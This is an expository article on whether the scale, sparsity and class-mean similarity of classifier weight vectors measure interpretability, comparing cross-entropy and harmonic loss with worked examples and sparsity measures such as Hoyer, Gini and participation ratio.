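# Scale and sparsity of learned weight vectors as measures of interpretability in classifiers trained with different losses

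## What does it mean for a class to have its own weight vector?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort handwritten marks into the digits 0 to 9, or the opening of a sentence by the word that comes next. In almost every neural network classifier, the last layer stores one list of numbers per class, called the class weight vector, and uses it to score how well an input fits that class. Training adjusts these numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, so different formulas for the loss produce different vectors.

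Some researchers inspect these vectors to judge how interpretable a loss makes a model, meaning how far a person can understand what the model does. They measure each vector's length (its scale), how many of its entries are near zero (its sparsity), and how closely it matches the average example of its class. The main recent case is harmonic loss, which *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed as an alternative to the standard cross-entropy loss, partly because its weight vectors converge to something a person can recognise.

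### A one-layer digit classifier

A simple example is a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. Laying the rows of pixels end to end turns each image into a vector x of 784 brightness values. The model stores a weight vector of the same length for each of the ten digits, for a total of 7,840 weights. Most versions also store ten biases, one per class, each of which is added to that class's score regardless of the image.

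To score an image for a class, the model multiplies each pixel by the weight in the same position and adds up the results, which gives the dot product of the two vectors. *Lecture 2*, a set of Stanford slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a four-pixel image with brightness values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, so the dot product is −97.9, and adding a bias of 1.1 gives a score of −96.8. The same image scores 437.9 for "dog".

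Scores like these can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score, then divides by the total, so that

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the score of class i. In another example from the slides, the true class scores 3.2 and its two rivals score 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The model has got this one wrong, and cross-entropy measures how wrong: it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class, here −ln(0.13) = 2.04. As *Lecture Notes* (2023), an introduction to network architectures, shows for the two-class case, the loss falls towards zero as the probability of the right answer approaches 1 and grows as that probability approaches 0.

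O'Reilly's *Not another MNIST tutorial with TensorFlow* starts training with every weight set to zero. All ten digits then get equal scores, so each has probability 0.1 and the loss is ln(10), about 2.3. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. With softmax and cross-entropy, each training image x adds η(1 − p)x to the weight vector of its true class and subtracts ηp·x from every other class's vector, where η is a small step size and p is the probability that the model currently gives to the class whose vector is being updated. An image that the model already classifies correctly with near certainty hardly changes the weights.

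With all weights starting at zero, the model gives every class a probability p of 0.1. If the ten digits are equally common and the first step averages over the whole training set, each class's vector becomes 0.1η(class mean − mean of all images). The vector for "3" is then positive where threes have more ink than digits in general and negative where they have less, so it shows how threes differ from other digits rather than simply what a three looks like. Later steps move the vector further from this form because the images that the model still gets wrong come to contribute most to each update.

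Most training runs also use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it. The usual reason for the penalty, given in the course notes *Linear classification*, is that it keeps any single input from having a very large influence on the scores by itself, and the model tends to do better on new data. According to the notes, there is no simple way to set the penalty's strength. People mostly try several values and keep the one that works best on data held out from training. This complicates comparisons of weight size, because two models can differ in scale only because one was trained with a stronger penalty.

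### Weights as pictures

Each weight in this model belongs to one pixel, so a class's 784 weights can be arranged in a 28×28 grid and shown as an image, with different colours for positive and negative values. *MNIST for ML beginners* uses blue for positive weights, where ink at that pixel counts in favour of the digit, and red for negative weights, where it counts against. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) shows the same kind of images but cautions that the model learned from flattened lists of numbers, with no information about their two-dimensional layout. Any shape a viewer sees in the grid therefore comes from regularities in the data.

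An old way to read these pictures is as templates. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a copy of notes for the Stanford course, explains that each row of the weight matrix "corresponds to a template (or sometimes also called a prototype)" for its class, and the model chooses the class whose template best fits the image. The notes compare this to nearest-neighbour classification, in which a program labels a new image by finding the most similar training image. A linear classifier uses only one image per class, which it learns instead of taking from the training set. O'Reilly's tutorial compares the ten vectors to cheat sheets that a teacher lays over an exam paper to mark it.

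Treating a weight vector as a template for its class is a good first approximation, with two limits. First, the dot product depends on more than how similar the template and the image are. It equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the image vector times the cosine of the angle between them, so doubling every weight doubles the score for the same image, even though the template looks the same. Second, each class has only one template. Li and colleagues include a class whose examples form three separate clusters in their list of hard cases for a linear classifier. In digit classification, sevens with a crossbar and sevens without one have to share a single vector, and the vector that best separates sevens from other digits may not look much like either.

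### When the inputs are no longer pixels

Larger networks put hidden layers between the image and the final layer. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The final layer receives only the output of the last hidden layer, which is called the representation of the input. The final layer can work as before, with one weight vector per class, but each vector now has as many entries as the representation. One of the small networks that Baek and colleagues train has hidden layers of 100 and 16 units, so each class weight vector has 16 entries. In their version of GPT-2, a small language model, each vector has 768 entries, and the classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next.

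The 16 hidden units can't be arranged into a picture of a digit, but a researcher can treat the representation as a point in a 16-dimensional space and ask what the directions there stand for. A feature direction is meant to stand for one class or one property of the input, and the further a representation lies along it, the more of that property the input is supposed to have. The class weight vector is one candidate for the direction of its class. Other feature directions come from differences between representations. If the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen" and equally long, the four points form a parallelogram, and the shared step is a plausible direction for gender. Baek and colleagues hypothesise that general models reason by combining such parallelograms, and they treat well-formed ones as a sign of interpretability.

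Hidden layers also change what it means for a weight vector to resemble its class. When the weights apply directly to pixels, it means that they look like the digit. With hidden layers, it means that the weight vector is close to the class mean, the average representation of the training examples in that class (the two line up in a limiting geometry called neural collapse). Checking this requires computing a distance or an angle, because a person can't see it by eye.

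Principal components are a common tool for looking at such spaces. They describe how a cloud of points, one per input or one per class, spreads out in different directions. Variance measures the spread along each direction, and the covariance matrix is enough to compute it for every direction, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. The first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance, the second has the greatest variance among the directions at right angles to the first, and so on. If the variances along the components of a three-dimensional cloud are 6, 3 and 1, the first two explain 90% of the total, so a two-dimensional plot along them loses little. Baek and colleagues use this share of the variance to measure what they call compression.

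Compression in this sense is different from sparsity. Points on a diagonal line through the origin can be described with one principal component, even though all of them except the origin may have no zero entries.

### What a different loss changes

Everything so far used softmax and cross-entropy. Another loss can use the same network and ten vectors but change how the model turns a representation into a probability and what counts as a perfect score.

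Softmax turns the dot-product scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. The loss cannot reach zero, because that probability would be 1 only if the true class's score exceeded the others by an infinite margin.

Squared error uses the scores directly, without converting them to probabilities. It sets a target for each score, typically 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, and sums the squared differences between the scores and their targets. A true-class score of 5 therefore adds as much to the loss as a score of −3, because both are 4 away from 1.

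Normalised softmax rescales the representation and the class weight vectors to length one before taking dot products. Each dot product is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is at most 1, however long the vectors were originally.

Harmonic loss measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance d from the representation to each class's weight vector and makes the probability of that class proportional to 1/dⁿ, where the exponent n is fixed in advance. The true class gets a perfect score when its weight vector equals the representation, so that the distance is zero.

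The name "cross-entropy" can mislead here, because harmonic loss also ends by taking the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Baek and colleagues point out that they use "cross-entropy loss" to mean the whole calculation from representation to loss, not just this last step. The two losses differ in the earlier steps. In harmonic loss with n = 1, the value in their small networks, distances of 1, 2 and 4 give probabilities of about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and doubling all three distances leaves the probabilities unchanged. With softmax, doubling the scores changes the probabilities. If the class that scored 5.1 in the Stanford example had been the right one, its loss would have been 0.14, and doubling all the scores would have cut it to 0.02 without changing which class came first.

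The exponent also matters a good deal. At n = 28, which Baek and colleagues chose for GPT-2, the same distances of 1, 2 and 4 would give practically all the probability to the nearest class.

*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026), which tries other distance measures in the harmonic formula, notes that scaling the representation alone leaves its cosine with a weight vector unchanged but generally changes the Euclidean distance between them. A class weight vector trained with harmonic loss therefore has to match its examples in length as well as direction, so it is a prototype in a fuller sense than the template of a dot-product classifier.

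### Two intuitions and a proxy

Judging a loss by its weight vectors rests on two intuitions. The first is that a vector is easier to read if it stays bounded in size and resembles its class than if it grows without limit and resembles nothing in particular. The second is that a vector with few non-zero entries is easier to read because a person has less to keep in mind. Baek and colleagues' pictures of the digit model appeal to both intuitions, since the harmonic weights look like digits on a nearly blank border.

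Both intuitions are reasonable, but they can conflict. A weight vector that looks like an average image of the digit zero needs non-zero entries at the many pixels where zeros have ink. The sparsest vector that still separates zeros from other digits might use only a few scattered pixels, and a person looking at them couldn't tell which digit they belonged to.

Length, a count of near-zero entries and distance from the class mean are also only proxies for what people understand. A proxy is a quantity used in place of one that is harder to measure, on the assumption that the two vary together. Baek and colleagues call measuring interpretability "inherently challenging in the absence of ground-truth representations" and offer compression and geometry as indicators of it.

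Shrinking a weight vector does not by itself make it easier to read. If all ten weight vectors and biases of the softmax digit model are divided by ten, the model still picks the same digit for every image, and pictures of the vectors look identical once the colour scale adjusts. Only the model's confidence changes. So if bounded size is a good sign, that must be because whatever keeps the vector bounded also makes it look like its class.

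Sparsity has a similar weakness once there are hidden layers. Rotating the representation and the class weight vectors together preserves every dot product, distance and angle, so every prediction stays the same under any of the four losses. The lengths of the vectors and the shares of variance along the principal components also stay the same. But the number of near-zero entries can change, and may go from most of them to none. Whether the sparser version is easier to understand depends on whether its individual units mean anything to a person, which cannot be determined from the weights of the final layer. This is less of a problem for the one-layer digit model, because its units are pixels, which a viewer understands. Even there, the direct test would be to show people the weights and see whether they can predict what the model will do with a new image.

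## How are the scale and sparsity of weight vectors measured?

The scale of a class weight vector w is its length, or L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

Here N is the number of entries. The norm is zero only when every entry is zero, and it has no upper limit. Baek and colleagues plot it against training steps to show whether the weights settle or keep growing. The same formula gives the norm of a whole layer if the sum covers every entry of every class's vector. Ten vectors of norm 3 give a layer norm of √90, or about 9.5, so a layer with more classes tends to have a larger norm even if no single vector does.

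In a network with hidden layers, a short weight vector may mean very little. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that a network trained with cross-entropy and weight decay can shrink its class weight vectors and enlarge its representations without changing any score. For example, a representation (2, 0) and a weight vector (2, 0) have a dot product of 4. If the weight vector shrinks to a tenth of its length, (0.2, 0), and the representation grows to (20, 0), the dot product is still 4.

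The norm also doesn't depend on how the weight is spread over the entries. The vectors (0, 0, 3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) both have length 3, although the first has only one nonzero entry and the second has four equal entries. Sparsity measures are meant to distinguish such vectors.

### Counting the small entries

The most direct way to measure sparsity is to choose a threshold ε and count the entries whose absolute value is below it. The count ranges from 0 to N, the number of entries. Baek and colleagues use a threshold of 0.01 in their pictures of the digit classifier's weights and colour the cells below it yellow. Their caption describes these cells as "values less than 0.01", but a count of near-zero weights has to use absolute values, because the caption's wording, read literally, would also include large negative weights.

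The weakness of this measure is that it depends on scale. Multiplying (0, 0, 3, 0) by 0.001 raises the number of entries below 0.01 from three to four. Doing the same to (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) raises it from zero to four, so the two vectors then look equally sparse. This matters when comparing losses, because shrinking a softmax classifier's weights and biases can raise the count without changing which digits it picks.

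Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, call this reliance on the threshold ε undesirable. Counting only exact zeros avoids having to choose ε, but they consider that "completely inappropriate" when there is noise, because a tiny value then counts the same as a large one. A threshold set relative to the vector, say 1% of its largest entry, would remove the dependence on scale, but someone would still have to choose the percentage.

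### Measures that ignore scale

Three other measures use the relative sizes of the entries and need no threshold. The first comes from Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, who wanted to control the sparsity of a method that rebuilds data, such as images of faces, by adding together non-negative building blocks. *DeepHoyer* (2019) later applied it to the weights of neural networks. It compares the L1 norm ‖w‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute entries, with the L2 norm:

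Hoyer(w) = (√N − ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂) / (√N − 1)

*Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) explains that the measure is well defined because the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ always lies between 1 and √N. The ratio is 1 when only one entry is non-zero and √N when all entries have the same size. The rest of the formula converts these two extremes into scores of 1 and 0, respectively.

The second measure, the Gini index, comes from economics, where it describes how unequally a population shares its wealth. To apply it to weights, sort the absolute values from smallest to largest and write |w|₍ₖ₎ for the k-th of them:

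Gini(w) = 1 − 2 Σₖ (|w|₍ₖ₎ / ‖w‖₁) · (N − k + ½)/N

The index multiplies each entry's share of the total by a factor that is largest for the smallest entry. It is 0 if all entries are equal and 1 − 1/N if only one of the N entries is nonzero, which is 0.75 for four entries and about 0.999 for the 784 weights of a digit.

The third measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many entries are in use:

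PR(w) = (Σᵢ wᵢ²)² / Σᵢ wᵢ⁴

The sparsity measure ranges from 1, when only one entry of the weight vector is nonzero, to N, when all N entries have the same magnitude, so a lower value means a sparser vector. If m entries have the same magnitude and the rest are zero, the measure equals m.

| Measure | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0, 0.003, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 3 | 3 | 0.003 |
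| Entries below 0.01 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Hoyer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gini | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 4 | 1 |

None of these three measures requires any entry to be near zero. For example, the vector (0.1, 0.1, 3, 0.1) has a Hoyer score of 0.90, although none of its entries is below 0.01. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) acknowledges for a similar reason that Hoyer's formula arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity, but uses it because rescaling does not change the score.

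### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

Hurley and Rickard set six criteria for a good measure of sparsity, four of them taken from work on wealth inequality, and used proofs and counterexamples to check fifteen common measures against them. The table gives their results for the measures above. They tested the reciprocal of the participation ratio, which they call κ₄, and the two meet or fail the same criteria.

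| Criterion | Threshold count | Participation ratio | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: moving some weight from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scaling: multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning: joining the vector to a copy of itself changes nothing | no | no | no | yes |
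| Bill Gates: once an entry is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies: adding an entry of zero raises sparsity | yes | no | yes | yes |

Of the original fifteen measures, only the Gini index meets all six criteria. A later measure, the PQ Index, also meets them, according to *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025).

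Hoyer's measure fails only the cloning criterion, which requires a vector's score to stay the same when the vector is joined to a copy of itself. Joining (0, 0, 3, 0) to its copy lowers the Hoyer score from 1 to 0.77, while the Gini index stays at 0.75. This matters less when comparing two losses that train the same network, because the vectors have the same length N, and Hurley and Rickard note that both measures satisfy all the criteria that apply when N is fixed. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* likewise calls cloning not crucial. Comparing the Hoyer scores of a network with 16-entry vectors and one with 768-entry vectors would be riskier.

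The participation ratio fails cloning and Babies because it estimates the number of entries rather than a share of them. Dividing it by N fixes both failures, but it still fails Robin Hood. In Hurley and Rickard's counterexample, moving 0.01 from the middle entry of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest gives (0.31, 0.99, 2). This should make the vector less sparse, but the participation ratio falls from 1.523 to 1.518, as if the vector had become sparser. The effect is small and probably harmless in practice.

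The Babies criterion, under which adding zeros to a vector increases its sparsity, needs care with images. Adding four blank pixels to (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) raises the Hoyer score from 0 to 0.45 and the Gini index from 0 to 0.5, even though the non-blank part of the image is unchanged. Digit images have blank borders, so part of a digit template's sparsity comes from the amount of empty space around the digit.

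### Many tiny weights

Gradient descent often leaves weights that are small but not zero, and Hoyer's measure is rather sensitive to them. Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for factor analysis in *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*. Factor analysis explains many observed variables by a few hidden factors. Each factor has a vector of loadings, one for each variable, and is easiest to name when a few loadings are large and the rest are negligible. The paper reports that a vector with 95% of its mass in a single entry scores only about 0.7 on Hoyer's measure.

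That number makes sense if mass means squared size. If one of ten entries has 95% of the sum of squares and the other nine share the rest equally, each small entry is about 8% of the large one and the Hoyer score is 0.70. If mass meant absolute size, the same split would give a score of 0.98.

To fix this, they replace the L1 and L2 norms in Hoyer's formula with higher-order norms, in which small entries count for less. They recommend orders 2 and 4. The ratio of those two norms is the fourth root of the participation ratio, so their measure is in effect a participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The ten-entry vector scores 0.97. Making both orders much higher is a mistake because every vector with a single largest entry then scores close to 1.

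Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues also require more than sparsity for interpretability. Their final index is the square root of the product of the sparsity score and the share of the variables' variance that the factors explain, so a model with very sparse loadings that explains almost nothing still gets a low score. A classifier would need a similar check, most obviously on its accuracy.

### Sign and position

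All the sparsity measures above use absolute values, so changing the signs of the weights doesn't affect them. They also don't depend on the order of the entries. Randomly shuffling the 784 pixels of a weight vector that looks like a three turns the picture into noise but leaves its norm, threshold count, Hoyer score, Gini index and participation ratio unchanged. This is probably the most serious limitation of using these measures as evidence that a picture is readable.

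In experiments with photographs of faces, Hoyer fixed the sparsity of the building blocks at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. As the value rose, the blocks changed from images of whole faces to images of local parts. Parts can be interpretable, but a class weight vector is supposed to represent the whole class, and increasing its sparsity might leave only a fragment of a digit. Hoyer says the application determines whether the building blocks should be sparse or the amounts of each block used in an image.

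### Comparing a vector with its class

To check whether a weight vector resembles its class, a researcher can compare it with the class mean μ. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is

cos(w, μ) = (w · μ) / (‖w‖₂ ‖μ‖₂)

The cosine between a weight vector and its class mean ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). It does not depend on length, so it can be 1 even when the weight vector is a hundred times longer than the class mean.

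A high cosine may be less impressive than it looks, because the class means of different digits already point in broadly similar directions. This is because pixel brightness is never negative and most digits have ink near the middle of the image. For example, class means of (5, 3) and (3, 5) have a cosine of 0.88. Subtracting their average, (4, 4), gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have a cosine of −1.

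Comparing weight vectors with either raw or centred class means can favour one loss over another. After the first training step from zero weights, a softmax vector matches the centred class mean perfectly and the raw mean less well, whereas a harmonic vector is supposed to approach the raw mean. Adding the same vector to every class's softmax weights also changes their cosines with the raw means without changing the probabilities. It is fairer to centre both sides by subtracting the average class mean from each class mean and the average weight vector from each weight vector.

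When length matters as well as direction, the natural measure is a distance. Koromilas and colleagues use the mean squared distance between each representation z and the weight vector of its true class:

(1/M) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − w_yᵢ‖²

where M is the number of examples and yᵢ is the class of example i. The value is 0 if every representation coincides with its class weight vector, and it has no upper limit. If all the vectors have length one, each squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so the measure runs from 0 to 4 and only angles count.

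Within one class, this distance equals the average squared distance of the examples from their mean, plus the squared distance of that mean from the weight vector. A weight vector at the class mean therefore still gets a poor score if the class is spread out. Handwritten sevens vary a lot, so no choice of weights in a one-layer network can bring their distance to zero. Reporting the two parts separately would show whether a large distance comes from a misplaced weight vector or from diverse examples.

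The distance also changes when the representation and weight vector are rescaled, even if their dot product stays the same. The representation (2, 0) and weight vector (2, 0) from the start of this section are at distance zero, but the pair (20, 0) and (0.2, 0), which has the same dot product, has a squared distance of about 392. For a softmax model, a large distance may therefore reflect a harmless difference in length, whereas with harmonic loss the distance determines the prediction.

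### Measuring a whole set of vectors

Another family of measures describes how a set of vectors spreads out, and these measures cannot be computed for a single weight vector. They all use the variances along the set's principal components, written λ₁ to λ_D from largest to smallest, where D is the number of dimensions in the space.

PC2 EV is the share of the total variance that belongs to the first two components, (λ₁ + λ₂)/Σλ. It runs from 2/D to 1. PCA@90% is the smallest number of components whose variances add up to at least 90% of the total, so it is a whole number between 1 and D. The effective rank uses all the variances. It divides each by the total to get shares pₖ and then computes

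ER = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

which is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and D if it is equal in every direction. For variances of 6, 3 and 1, PC2 EV is 0.9, PCA@90% is 2 and the effective rank is about 2.45.

Papers apply these formulas to different vectors. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* computes PC2 EV and PCA@90% on the representations that reach the final layer, and for language models it reports the share of the first five components instead of the first two. Baek and colleagues analyse embeddings, the vectors that a network stores for its possible inputs, such as the numbers in an addition task. In their GPT-2, the embeddings and the class weight vectors are the same matrix, so the measures also describe the weight vectors, although only as a set.

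The effective rank also depends on which matrix it is computed from. Koromilas and colleagues define it with the singular values of a matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions. Applying this definition to a covariance matrix gives the formula above. Applying it directly to a matrix of centred vectors uses the square roots of the variances, up to a common factor, so the cloud with variances 6, 3 and 1 has an effective rank of 2.82 instead of 2.45. Koromilas and colleagues use covariance matrices for representations but the weight matrix itself for class weight vectors, so their values for the two are not strictly comparable.

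They also compute an effective rank within each class and for the means of the K classes. For the means, the ideal value is K − 1, based on a proof that the means are equally spaced in the ideal case. Within a class, they list 0 as the ideal because all examples should shrink to a single point. But the formula only uses shares of variance, so the value is at least 1 for any class with spread, and shrinking a class to a thousandth of its size doesn't change it. The mean squared distance is a better check of whether a class has become compact.

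*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* treats a higher PC2 EV and a lower PCA@90% as signs of more structured, interpretable features. In its language experiments, it also lists effective rank under model performance and treats a high value as good, because a low one can mean that the network has collapsed onto a few dimensions. None of these measures depends on what the directions represent. For example, if one of 16 independent units has ten times the standard deviation of each of the others, PC2 EV is 88%, regardless of what makes that unit vary.

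### Compression and parallelograms

Baek and colleagues propose two indicators, compression and geometry. Their description of compression refers to "sparse, low-dimensional representations", but they measure it by explained variance, which captures only low dimensionality, because a rotation can change sparsity without changing explained variance.

For geometry, they test whether pairs of words with the same relation form parallelograms. They take two pairs from a list, such as jump–jumped and fasten–fastened, and project the four embeddings onto the first two principal components. If a word splits into several tokens, they use the last one. Calling the projected embeddings Eᵢ (jump), Eⱼ (jumped), Eₘ (fasten) and Eₙ (fastened), they define the parallelogram loss as

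ℓ = ‖Eᵢ + Eₙ − Eⱼ − Eₘ‖ / σ, with σ = √((1/V) Σₖ ‖Eₖ‖²)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The top of the fraction is the difference between the step from "fasten" to "fastened" and the step from "jump" to "jumped". It is zero when the two steps have the same length and direction. Dividing by σ, the typical length of an embedding, means that enlarging all the embeddings together changes nothing. Despite its name, nobody trains the model on this loss; Baek and colleagues compute it afterwards, on 10,000 such quadruples from twelve lists of word pairs.

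The loss has no upper limit, and a low value does not guarantee a clear parallelogram. If σ is 1, two steps of length 1 that differ in direction by 20 degrees give a loss of 0.35, while two steps of length 0.1 in opposite directions give only 0.2. A model that places related words very close together can therefore get a low loss without encoding the relation. Dividing by the average length of the two steps would correct for this. The projection is another weakness, because two steps that agree in the plane of the first two components may differ in the hundreds of dimensions outside it.

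Baek and colleagues acknowledge that they lack ground-truth representations, but this is less of a problem in some of their small tasks, where the right answer is known. In one, a network must complete parallelograms on a 5 × 5 grid of points, so the correct embeddings form a flat grid and a PC2 EV of 100% is the right target. That target can be wrong even for a small task, such as deciding whether two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 5. A natural solution sorts the numbers into five tight, equally spaced groups, and two components explain only half the variance of that arrangement. For photographs, Baek and colleagues say it is hard to define a correct representation at all, beyond expecting similar images to lie near one another.

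## Why does the loss decide how large weight vectors grow?

Training moves the weights towards lower loss, so their eventual size depends on where the loss is lowest. Cross-entropy often has no minimum at any finite weights, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. Harmonic loss can have a minimum at finite weights, but this depends on whether the representations are fixed.

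### Cross-entropy has no best finite weights on separable data

Suppose a classifier has two classes and a single training input, x = 1. The true class has weight a and the other class has weight −a, so their scores are a and −a, and the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−2a)). The loss is 0.127 at a = 1 and 0.0025 at a = 3. The model picks the right class for any positive a, but increasing a still lowers the loss, which never reaches zero at any finite a.

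The same thing happens with any linearly separable training set, meaning one for which some choice of weights gives every example's true class the highest score. For an example x with true class y, let mⱼ = (w_y − wⱼ)·x be the lead of the true class over class j. The loss on that example is

ln(1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ)), summed over the wrong classes j.

If all the leads are positive, doubling every weight doubles every lead and shrinks every exponential. Repeated doubling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. But the exponentials are never exactly zero, so any finite weights leave a positive loss, which larger weights can reduce.

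This means gradient descent never reaches a point where it would stop. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof, for two classes, that the slope of the loss is never zero at finite weights. If a weight vector w* separates the data, then a small move in the direction of w* from any starting point lowers the loss on every example.

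A deep network that makes no training errors has separable representations by definition. The one-layer digit classifier probably cannot separate its training images, because linear models get some of them wrong. Some of its weights could still grow without limit. If a pixel near the edge has ink only in training images of sevens, raising its weight for "7" lowers the loss on those images without affecting the loss on the others.

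### The norm grows with the logarithm of training time

Each gradient descent step in the one-number example adds η(1 − p) to a, where p is the probability of the true class and η is the step size. With η = 1, a step adds about 0.12 at a = 1 and only 0.0025 at a = 3. Going from a = 3 to a = 4 takes about 1,300 steps, and from 4 to 5 about 9,500. After t steps, a is roughly ½ ln(2t).

Soudry and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. For almost all separable datasets, and with small enough steps, the weight vector of class k after t steps is

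w_k(t) = ŵ_k ln t + ρ_k(t)

where ρ_k stays bounded. The vectors ŵ_k are the shortest ones (by total squared length) for which the true class leads every rival by at least 1 on every training example. Since ŵ_k ln t keeps growing and ρ_k doesn't, the direction of w_k settles on that of ŵ_k. It settles very slowly. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, whereas the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, so the weights may still be turning long after the loss looks negligible.

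The direction also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, did not reach this limiting direction in two million epochs (passes through the training data) on a small dataset. Adding momentum to gradient descent did not change the limiting direction.

For deep networks the theorem applies exactly only in special cases, for example if the representations stop changing and only the final layer keeps learning. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used cross-entropy without weight decay and recorded the norm of the last layer:

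| Epoch | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 2000 | 4000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 13.6 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.54 |
| Training error | 4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

The growth is only roughly logarithmic, since doubling the training time adds anywhere from 0.7 to 3.1 to the norm. It continues after the training error reaches zero. Between epochs 2000 and 4000, the norm rises by 6% while the validation error hardly changes. Someone who judged the network by its norm or its validation loss would think it had got slightly worse, but the loss rises partly because larger weights make the model more confident on the images it still gets wrong.

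Weight decay stops the growth, but then the strength of the penalty determines the norm. In the one-number example, adding a penalty of λa² to the loss gives a finite best value of a, about 1.06 for λ = 0.1, 1.96 for λ = 0.01 and 2.92 for λ = 0.001. All three models make the same choice for every input. The norm of a cross-entropy classifier therefore depends partly on training time and the amount of weight decay. Matching these settings may not make a comparison with a different loss fair, because the same penalty can have quite a different effect under that loss.

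### How harmonic loss puts the target at a finite distance

In harmonic loss, the step from the distances dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − x‖ to probabilities is a function that Baek and colleagues call HarMax:

pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ)

and the loss is −ln p_y for the true class y. Dividing through by 1/d_yⁿ gives

ln(1 + Σ (d_y/dⱼ)ⁿ), again summed over the wrong classes j.

This loss has the same form as cross-entropy, with powers of distance ratios in place of exponentials of score differences. HarMax is softmax applied to scores of −n ln dᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance between the representation and the weight vector of class i. As with cross-entropy, the loss reaches zero only when the true class has an infinite score, but here a weight vector of finite length can produce that score by coinciding with the representation.

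The one-number example shows the difference. With x = 1, weights a and −a, and n = 1, the distances are |1 − a| and |1 + a|, and the two losses are:

| a | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.0025 | 0.000000002 |
| Harmonic | 0.288 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.598 |

Harmonic loss is zero at a = 1 and rises as a increases beyond that. For very large a, the loss approaches ln 2 (about 0.693), the same as for guessing between two classes, because both weight vectors are so far from the input that they are almost equally distant from it.

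Baek and colleagues suggest setting the exponent n to about √D, where D is the smaller of the embedding dimension and the intrinsic dimensionality of the data (roughly, how many independent ways the data vary). They reason that distances between random points become nearly equal in high dimensions, with relative differences of order 1/√D. Raising the ratio of two such distances to the power √D keeps the difference noticeable, since (1 + 1/√D)^√D approaches e as D grows. The 28 for GPT-2 comes from √768, which is about 27.7. With that exponent, two distances that differ by 3.6% give odds of about 2.7 to 1, compared with 1.036 to 1 for n = 1.

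A large exponent is needed more when there are many classes. Suppose 50,000 wrong tokens all lie at distance 1 from a representation. For the right token to get a probability of one half with n = 1, its weight vector must lie within 1/50,000 of the representation. With n = 28, a distance of 0.68 is enough. The exponent determines how close a weight vector has to come before the model is confident, but it doesn't change the point where the loss is zero.

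### The two toy cases

Baek and colleagues illustrate the difference by using Adam to train one layer with each loss on two tiny datasets in the plane. In the first dataset, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to different classes. The weight vectors trained with harmonic loss end up exactly on the points, and their norm levels off. Those trained with cross-entropy are (2.89, 3.27) and (−3.48, −3.42) when training stops, and their norm is still rising.

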